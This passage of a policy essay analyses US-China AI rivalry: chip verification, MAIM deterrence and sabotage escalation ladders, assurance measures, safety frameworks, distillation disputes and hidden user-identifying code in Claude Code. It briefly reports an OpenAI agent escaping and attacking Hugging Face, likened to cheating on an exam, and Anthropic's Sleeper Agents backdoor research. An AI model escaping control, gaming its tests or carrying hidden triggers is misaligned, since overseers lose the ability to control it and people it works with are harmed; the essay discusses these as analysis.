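Using two processors looks the most promising for governments that trust each other this little, since neither has to believe the other's claims about its own part. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be tolerable, with the cost of security rising from perhaps 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

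Both sides would also have to watch the factories, because a perfect design is no use if somebody alters it in production. Aarne and Petrie suggest permanent observers from each bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If testers examine one chip in a thousand and a cheat has slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the chance that they pick at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

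The chance of detection rises to about 95% with 3,000 altered chips but is under 10% with 100. Sampling would therefore be quite good at catching a country trying to train a large model secretly, which takes many chips. It would do little against theft of an existing model, for which a single altered device may be enough.

The rules would have to apply to American chips as well. The Chip Security Act covers exports, so it would require nothing of a data centre in Texas. A verifiable agreement would need an inventory of chip factories and large data centres in both countries, including Chinese ones that use Huawei's chips, and a way to deal with the many chips already in use that lack the new hardware. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspection of its missiles in 1970, and there is little sign that Washington or Beijing would welcome foreign observers in its chip factories today. As a much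 smaller first step, data centres in both countries could ping servers that the two governments ran jointly and that had no power to switch anything off.

China would also want something in return. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that location checks could allow "increased flexibility in export controls", but NBC News explains that supporters have countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia in mind. An offer to sell China better chips if it accepted checks that also applied in the United States would test whether Beijing objects to the checks or to the embargo. Congress is instead preparing to put location checks in the same bill as a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

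## Threatening to disable a rival's AI project

Governments use export controls to slow a rival by keeping chips out of its hands. If a government thought this was not enough, it could threaten to disable the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such threats could prevent a war over AI. (Dan Hendrycks directs the American research group Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI.) They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

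Patell and Guest explore nearly the opposite approach, in which the leading country reassures its rivals so that nobody feels a need to attack its AI projects.

### The MAIM argument

Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is ahead. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, that it would therefore sabotage American projects, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If all three are true and both governments know it, neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

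Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years. They add that the country attempting it might lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

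The proposed escalation ladder runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The lower rungs show that the attacker is serious and give the target a chance to stop.

The threat works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to accept inspections and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees the protection as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this approach to the ABM Treaty, which also preserved deterrence by limiting defence.

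In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting this stand-off or recommending it. Delaney later concluded that they were doing both. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks, but they want states to keep attacks possible.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

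MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and find most comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful. They think the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer parallel. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

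A nuclear launch is also unmistakable, while companies automate research gradually. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that an early stage of the feedback loop is arguably already visible, because coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies. A red line at "full automation" would have to fall somewhere between what those companies do openly today and the outcome everyone fears.

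Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure without saying how much damage would provoke one, and nobody has taken down the power grid. This is a fair point about vagueness, but a rival might not notice that a laboratory had stopped needing its researchers, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

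Several critics focus on this problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal allows, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that the proposal's reasoning is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, but the state needs something like inspections to know when to make the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Drawing the line there would also delay many benefits of AI.

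The critics also doubt that the threat would deter a country from pursuing its project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. If trying leaves the country no worse off than giving up, it may as well try. To deter, the threat needs to carry an extra penalty, most obviously a wider war.

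Sabotage might not destroy the project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can also restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. In two series of tabletop exercises in which players ran rival AI programmes, covert sabotage was common and slowed both sides, but MIRI's author had not seen it stop either side's programme. These games had few players and are weak evidence about governments.

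Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it stops nobody. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This claim is more modest than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests, because the threat would burden a rival's project without assuring that it malfunctions.

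### Pressure to act early

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also think resilience would stabilise the competition. Hardening a data centre is therefore stabilising under the rideout strategy but not under MAIM, although both theories appeal to the Cold War.

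An example with invented numbers suggests when each is right. Country B thinks there is a 30% chance that country A's project will let A dominate B, a loss of 100 for B. Attacking the project means a loss of 20 for B, mostly because it might start a war. In a year B will know for certain whether the project is dangerous, and will still have time to attack. The table gives B's expected loss from each choice.

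| A's project | Attack now | Wait, then attack only if it is dangerous | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays exposed (an attack works 80% of the time) | 26 | 12 | 30 |
| Hardens during the year (80% now, 20% later) | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| Already hardened (20%) | 44 | 30 | 30 |

B waits if the project stays exposed, and has no reason to attack if A has already hardened it. The danger arises while A is still hardening the project, because B can see its chance disappearing and attacks at once, even though the project is probably harmless. An American government that announced a two-year programme to protect its data centres would create this danger, whatever it intended.

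The calculation also shows why observation matters. If B cannot find out in time whether the project is dangerous, it can no longer choose to wait, and attacking now is better for B than doing nothing, even if the project stays exposed. The margin is small, though, and doing nothing becomes the better choice if B's loss from attacking rises from 20 to 25. A promise of retaliation would work in roughly this way.

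The bottom row isn't entirely safe either. B's expected loss is 30 rather than 12, so it has more reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the October 2026 argument's three authors, adds that if projects resisted every form of sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack. Crises might then be rare but very dangerous.

### One set of preparations, two readings

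In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state, had entered American infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. Patell and Guest note that groups like this may already have something close to a kill switch for the power supply of important military data centres.

Under MAIM, such access would help keep the peace by making a Chinese threat believable, but American officials treated it as preparation for an attack. Beijing would presumably see American hackers inside a Chinese data centre the same way, since in 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over the mere possibility of a remote shutdown function.

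Both readings are defensible. A missile on a submarine is mainly useful for retaliation, and a government can display it in a parade without making it less effective. Secret access to a rival's network, by contrast, is as useful in a war over Taiwan as in a dispute about superintelligence. It stops working once the rival finds it, so its owner cannot reveal it to prove that the threat is real, and the target usually learns of it by discovering an intruder.

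Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the country bidding for total dominance is the coercive one. They think such a bid could count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes.

Dropping the phrase "act of war" would not settle the disagreement. The act in question is a private company training better models and letting them do more of its research. Washington would call that business. Beijing would call it an attack only if it believed the models threatened the Chinese state's survival, a factual claim that nobody can check in advance.

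Interests also matter, because both sides face the threat but the leader has more to lose. Wildeford and Delaney observe that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States may not want to give up a chance to change it. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds, but here the objection would come from the United States.

A Chinese reader could also be suspicious of the paper as a whole. According to Hatz, its other two parts are about using AI to make the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Only the deterrence part proposes the same limits for both countries.

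The critics Delaney reviews work at American research groups, so their debate covers China mainly through American predictions of what it would do. Delaney thinks China would care enough about its sovereignty to take large risks. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models lead to superintelligence, and China may expect to copy or steal whatever the Americans build. China would also fear a nuclear response. Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage, because it has less hope of catching up.

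Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying them gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

This is one person's judgment of the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will delay American AI by at least six months. The result changes a lot with its inputs (three estimates of 80% would give 51%).

Rendall and colleagues are doubtful about such threats for simpler reasons. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. They think the risk of an attack would rise sharply if one country's AI were plainly improving itself, and the United States did risk nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

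### Promising not to use a lead

Patell and Guest accept that a frightened rival might attack, but try to reduce the fear. Their formal model shows how hard this is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aggressive leading country would gain 50 by crushing its rivals and a restrained one would gain nothing. Either kind of leader would lose 20 if war broke out before it had won. Both can make a promise with a penalty for breaking it.

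If the penalty is 60, even the aggressive leader keeps its promise, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces to feel safe. If the penalty is 40, the aggressive leader makes the promise, avoids the war, then breaks its promise and ends up 10 better off. In the basic model, the promise never reveals which kind of leader is making it, because an aggressive leader always does better by making the same promise.

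They therefore look for measures that would raise the penalty or make betrayal physically difficult.

| Measure | What it would cost or risk | How credible Patell and Guest think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy and assurances | Almost nothing, which is the problem | Useful only alongside stronger measures |
| Instructing American AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Training sometimes fails, and officials could change the instructions | A real signal, but far from a guarantee |
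| Chips that block certain dangerous abilities | Years of engineering, and a model without them could still help design weapons | Uncertain |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Little, but foreigners may not notice and people change | Probably weak alone |
| More oversight of secret AI-based weapons | May reveal that such weapons are coming | Modest, but probably worth the risk |
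| Consulting Congress before any first strike | Presidents would lose some freedom to act | Raises the political price of breaking a promise |
| Placing American chips abroad, for a host country to seize if the United States breaks its word | A very large deposit that a powerful country might take back by force | Among the more promising signals, but speculative |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Most of the arsenal would need them, and nobody must be able to fool them | Very strong if rivals could verify it, which is not yet possible |
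| Automatic shutdown of key American systems after a first strike | A false alarm could be disastrous | Speculative |

They think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might reassure a rival that is not already certain of American dominance and hostility.

Some measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for weapons invented by AI, China might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have such weapons soon. Patell and Guest mention this risk, which is another case of rivals interpreting the same act differently.

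An American might object that this concedes too much to an adversary. Proponents answer that the concessions would protect the United States itself from a preventive war. They point out that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory, although its decision to deploy MIRVs shows that it did not always do so.

The evidence on American self-restraint is mixed at best. Presidents have found ways around Congress's war powers, as in 2011, when the executive branch argued that air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities". The Trump administration held that it needed no approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. A 2014 reform bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a fast automated strike.

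Automatic penalties have one precedent, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism against Iran in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 without any automatic penalty. A Chinese official who studied this case would learn that such mechanisms can bind the weaker party.

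Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it was dominant. But crushing China might still not be worth it, because it could mean lost trade, diverted resources and some risk of nuclear retaliation. China therefore has a reason for hope that does not depend on American promises, though a government probably wouldn't stake its survival on it.

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines the two routes differently, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. If the invented example above is right, assurances would need to come before the hardening, or the rival would see only that its chance to act was disappearing.

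### The danger that a promise does not cover

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence brings three risks: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. A perfect promise of restraint would remove much of the risk of war but would not reduce the risk of losing control. If American engineers lost control of a superintelligent system, China would be in danger however good American intentions had been. A Chinese government that feared this could still want to disable the project.

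MAIM addresses loss of control, since it threatens reckless projects as well as aggressive ones. But a threatened laboratory has reasons to hurry and to work in secret, and Rendall and colleagues think both make an accident more likely.

They recommend that each country share what it learns about keeping AI under control, even if the other shares nothing. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or rogue Soviet weapon would have endangered Americans too. They also see sharing as a signal of cooperative intentions, though it seems a weak one, since even an aggressive country would not want its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing would still make both countries safer, and neither would have to trust the other first.

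How much a country could share is less clear. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A country can describe the principle of a lock without giving away its weapon designs, but to explain how it controls a frontier model, it might have to reveal a good deal about how it built the model.

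## How companies and governments read each other's safety commitments

Outsiders can rarely see how a company controls its most capable models, so they mostly have to judge by what it publishes. The main document is usually a safety framework, where the developer lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Chinese companies have also made promises, and several American companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026. Rivals have to decide whether a company means its promises and whether it would keep them if that meant falling behind.

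### Promises that depend on competitors

Several American developers have said in writing that their safeguards may depend on what their rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of February 2025 that it might adopt some protections only if others in the field did too.

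Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the dangers of its models. It argued that one company's pause would do little good while competitors carried on.

If a competitor has already released a model that helps people build biological weapons, an American company prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. But the competitor may be Chinese, and the American company decides whether the competitor's safeguards are good enough. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the American promise lasts only until an American company says a Chinese company's safeguards are inadequate.

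A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival does is fairly safe if companies can see each other's safeguards accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American and a Chinese company both score 8 out of 10 for safeguards. Each has promised to stay at 8 unless the other drops, and then it may fall to one point above the other. If each underestimates the other by one point, it sees a 7 and stays at 8. If each underestimates the other by two points, the American company sees a 6 and moves to 7. The Chinese company sees that 7 as a 5 and moves to 6. After eight such moves, the Chinese company has no safeguards and the American company has almost none, although neither has broken its policy.

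In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body close to China's industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. The commitments have no clause about competitors. They also set no level of danger at which a company must stop, so a signatory would have little need for an exemption.

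In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework closer to American ones. Its "yellow lines" give early warning that a model is becoming dangerous, and its "red lines" mark what a developer must not cross. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves. The researchers tested a range of recent models and judged that none had crossed a red line. But the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose models worry Washington most.

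The newest American promises have deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments of 29 September.

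| Commitment | Main promise | What someone abroad could check |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' frameworks | Test for listed dangers and add safeguards as models become more dangerous | The text, later changes to it, and whatever test results the company publishes |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | Safety teams, testing, security and openness | Who signed, and little else |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 | Stop at red lines | The method, and its results on models that others can also test |
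| White House accord, 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Whether a company names an auditor on time, but not what the auditor finds unless somebody publishes it |

In September, Chinese state television asked for proof that American rules bind American companies. Outside audits are a partial answer, but they are voluntary and probably won't impress Beijing if the findings stay private.

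Released Chinese models are easier for a rival to check than released American ones. An American researcher can download Kimi K3, attack it for months and publish the results. A Chinese researcher would have to break Anthropic's rules to test Claude, because the company bars users in China. The London think tank Chatham House writes that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. That seems right about training but not about weights, since leading Chinese companies already publish theirs. Unreleased models may matter most. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, but there is no sign that American or Chinese companies give the rival country that kind of access.

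### Mythos and the head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations, mostly ones that maintain important software, so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that banks were making urgent repairs. The US Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks and planned to do the same for smaller ones.

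On the cautious reading, delaying general release gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model to look for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mythos finds 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 15% of the remaining ones each week. After 12 weeks, about 140 are left. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers could have looked for all 1,000.

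But it matters who gets the head start. In the example, 522 flaws are still open after four weeks. People with access to Mythos can know about them, while a Chinese bank running the same software cannot. The bank benefits once the repairs are public and it installs them, but until then it has to trust that American agencies are not using what American companies have found. Since 2021, China has created a similar worry for Americans by requiring companies to report flaws in their products within 48 hours to a platform run by its industry ministry.

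There is also evidence that Anthropic cares about the lead itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies in the United States and other democracies need better models than China's to prevail. It also quotes an old Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Someone who believed this would have a reason to keep a very strong model away from China whether or not it was dangerous.

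Not everyone in China took the cynical view. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI's risks were growing, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The think tank warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises.

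The events of June fit neither reading well. Lawfare reports that an official told Axios the Trump administration had tried to get Anthropic to delay its new models and the company had refused. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised concerns with the government about the models' safeguards. A security expert who reviewed the evidence told the Washington Examiner (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*) that Amazon's researchers had obtained output from the models that could help find vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. Lawfare notes that a government institute had found no universal way around them in more than 1,000 hours of testing.

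The government then used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Mythos and its sister model, Fable, for several weeks. The Washington Examiner's headline links the limits to suspected Chinese access. If the headline is right, keeping the models from China was part of the purpose. But if the government had wanted only to stay ahead, it would have been reluctant to shut off two of the country's best models. Anthropic might have accepted the delay if caution had been its only concern.

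### Open weights and the copying charge

While Anthropic restricted Mythos, Chinese companies released their best models for free. In a commentary on AI and global governance published in Shanghai, Zhou Li (2026) describes three releases from the summer: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it fourth of 189 models. Companies and universities can run all three on their own computers without paying for a licence. Zhou adds that they can cost a tenth or less of the price of comparable closed American models.

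Zhou presents this as China opening its technology to the world and as a strong challenge to companies that profit from keeping models closed, and it can be both. Commercial motives explain some of the pattern, since a company that is behind can win users by giving its model away. Alibaba publishes many models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, closed. But the policy is not unique to China. Zhou notes that Meta released an open version of its strongest model in August.

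The American worry is that nobody can take back a downloaded model. Anthropic could suspend Mythos in June because it ran on computers the company controlled. Moonshot could not do the same with Kimi K3, whose weights people can download, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

Zhou reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, the best result in the world and ahead of GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. He lists this as an achievement, but an American official would see a model that anyone can download outperforming one that Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at finding flaws. A single test does not show that GLM-5.3 is as useful to a real attacker as Mythos 5. Still, if the result holds up more widely, restricting Mythos gives defenders much less time than Anthropic intended.

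The same ability helps defenders. Xiao notes that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) made the open model that Hugging Face used to contain the escaped OpenAI agent in July. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that the bigger risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Delangue's company hosts open models, so he too has an interest in this view.

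American officials and companies also say that Chinese companies built these models partly by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the three allegedly held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy engineer could easily produce, so the volume from a typical account would not have looked odd. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it identified MiniMax from the data attached to requests and from the timing of its product plans. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

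That is fairly strong evidence that MiniMax copied. It is much harder to say how much copying contributed to Chinese progress. Quantity is a poor guide, because developers use copied answers late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model a lot. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. If each contained 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), that would be 6.8 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as many. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 five months after Anthropic's accusation, so the February figures are little help in judging that model. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones.

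China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and, again, of "AI hegemonism." The charge of double standards has some force. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate training method in general, and American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The cases differ in that the Chinese companies allegedly violated Anthropic's terms and used fake accounts to do it.

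The copying accusation is also partly a safety argument, because Anthropic says copied models may keep the dangerous abilities and lose the safeguards. According to a June 2026 Fortune report, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying that month and then asked for tighter export controls. A reader in Beijing would see a company asking its government to handicap a competitor in the name of safety. The request does serve both safety and Anthropic's competitive interests. American officials had already called the copying "unacceptable" in an April memo.

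### The hidden code in Claude Code

Anthropic also took its own measures against copying, and one of them gave Beijing its best evidence yet for its suspicions of American software. On 30 June a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code to identify Chinese users.

The Chinese technology site CNMO (2026) describes how the code worked. If a user connected through a proxy (an intermediary server that can hide where a request comes from), the tool checked whether the computer's clock was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone. It also compared the proxy's address with a built-in list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It then hid the result from users in the text it sent to Anthropic, by changing the punctuation of a date or using a slightly different apostrophe. Anthropic had added the code on 2 April.

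The hidden signals could transmit very little. A choice between a dash and a slash answers one yes-or-no question, and a choice among, say, four kinds of apostrophe could answer two more, for a total of three per request. Claude Code already sends Anthropic the user's instructions and much of the user's code, because the model cannot help without them, so the hidden signals added only a guess about who the user was. The secrecy was the serious problem, since a company that hides one signal may be hiding others.

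On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned that Claude Code has a "security backdoor" that can cause serious harm. According to the warning, published by 第一财经 as *工信部发布防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026), versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 could send a user's region and identity markers to a remote server without consent. The database tells users to uninstall those versions or upgrade to one without the code, and to watch outgoing connections from sensitive networks.

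Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor". It told AFP for *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) that the mechanism checked time zones and whether requests came through domains linked to unsupported regions or known problem users. The company also said that people in China should not have been using the tool at all, as reported by Chow (2026), in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. One of its staff had already called the code an experiment against unauthorised resale and distillation, and Anthropic removed it. (CNMO says that the experiment began in March. Tom's Hardware (2026) says June, which does not fit the version dates.)

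Part of this quarrel is about the word "backdoor", which usually means a hidden way into a system. Nobody has shown that this code let Anthropic take control of anything. If both sides called it "hidden code that showed Anthropic whether a user seemed to be Chinese", they would agree on what happened. They would still disagree about whether an American company may do this, so most of the quarrel is about interests.

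The Chinese ministry's notice looks more like a security measure than retaliation. It was specific and, on the main facts, correct. It also let Chinese users keep using Claude Code once they had upgraded, even though the product's maker forbids them to use it. A year earlier, Chinese regulators had alleged backdoors in Nvidia's H20 chip without publishing any evidence.

Alibaba's decision is easier to read as retaliation, since Anthropic had accused it of copying Claude the month before the ban was announced. Xiao writes that the government's notice prompted the ban, but Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, reports that Alibaba announced it internally on 2 July, six days before the notice, with effect from 10 July. Alibaba told staff to use its own tool, Qoder, instead, and Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is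 flagged*, lists ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu among the other companies that stood to gain. But almost any large company would react badly to learning that a supplier had secretly labelled its staff, so Alibaba would probably have banned the tool without the quarrel, though perhaps less quickly.

In 2024 Anthropic researchers published "Sleeper Agents", a paper showing that a model can learn to behave well until it meets a trigger, and that ordinary safety training may not remove the hidden behaviour. They meant it as a warning about what could go wrong with AI. *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, connects the paper to the Claude Code affair, and the title suggests that Antiy saw "Sleeper Agents" as advance notice. This seems unfair, because the paper concerned behaviour hidden inside a model and Claude Code's check was ordinary software.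 But Antiy's reading shows how a rival can treat published safety research as evidence of what the publisher is able and willing to do.

### Qiushi on loss of control

In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

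Most of Qing Yuan's essay is about other topics, including forged recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then complains that "individual countries" impose repeated export controls and form exclusive clubs, clearly criticizing the United States without naming it. But Qing Yuan also says, much as American critics of Chinese open-weight models do, that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce false content and that flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026.

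A follow-up on Qiushi's website on 27 November 2026 proposes remedies that are milder than the journal's warning. It calls for safety red lines, without specifying them, and for AI to remain under human control. It wants countries to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It opposes any single model of regulation and any stretching of "national security". Starting with less sensitive subjects suggests that the government does not see extinction as a near-term danger, since it would presumably want to discuss that first.

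Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. His assessment concerns how much official weight the words carry and leaves open whether China's leaders believe them. American analysts have little evidence on that question beyond the party's other publications.

Two pieces in Chinese party media suggest that China's concern about AI safety did not appear suddenly to suit a diplomatic moment. In January, People's Daily ran a conversation about superintelligence (2026) between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In July, Qiushi's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on the Hugging Face attack. Zhong compares the OpenAI agent to a student who leaves the exam and searches the teacher's office for the answers. The commentary quotes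 the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, gives Yann LeCun's opposing view, and explains why a system with no ill will can still do great harm by pursuing a single goal. Its headline is a question about who should take the blame, and Zhong mostly blames the United States, arguing that it pays too little attention to safety.

Zhong's piece is propaganda, but its explanation of the danger is careful and mostly right. It is also in Chinese, and Qiushi's main readers are party officials, so it probably wasn't written to frighten Americans. Telling those officials that AI might threaten human survival makes it harder to treat the subject as an American invention.

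### Is safety talk a tactic?

Commentators in both countries say the other side talks about safety to slow its rival. Chen Xia, the columnist who expected little from the September summit, also thinks Washington wants global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind, according to Asia Times. Trump has said that fears of an AI catastrophe help China.

The best evidence for the Chinese suspicion comes from American officials. In May, Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" and that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. He said he wanted to put American best practices and values into the models and "roll those out to the world". American safety arguments also tend to come with measures that would slow China, such as chip controls, action against distillation and pressure on open models. Pakistan's foreign minister warned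 the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

Amodei's proposals raise a similar problem. Tech Policy Press (2026) describes his plan for compulsory independent testing of every model above a computing-power threshold for four risks, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet such requirements, and Anthropic is one of them.

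Safety has done American companies some harm, which is evidence against the view that their safety talk is a national tactic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, but that claim is easy to make and hard to check. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is more convincing evidence, because it embarrassed the company and gave Chinese commentators their best example. The suspension of Mythos and Fable cost Anthropic weeks of business. President Trump also dismisses safety talk, which he would probably repeat if it were a national tactic.

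The Chinese statements are hard to describe as an attempt to slow the United States. Neither the Qiushi essay nor the follow-up asks the United States to pause, and both object to American measures that hold other countries back. If Chinese safety talk is a tactic, it is mainly meant to stop America from slowing China and to win over poorer countries that want cheap AI. Chinese state media have also accused Amodei of "fearmongering" about dangers that Qiushi now describes in similar terms. This looks more like disagreement among people in one system than a plan.

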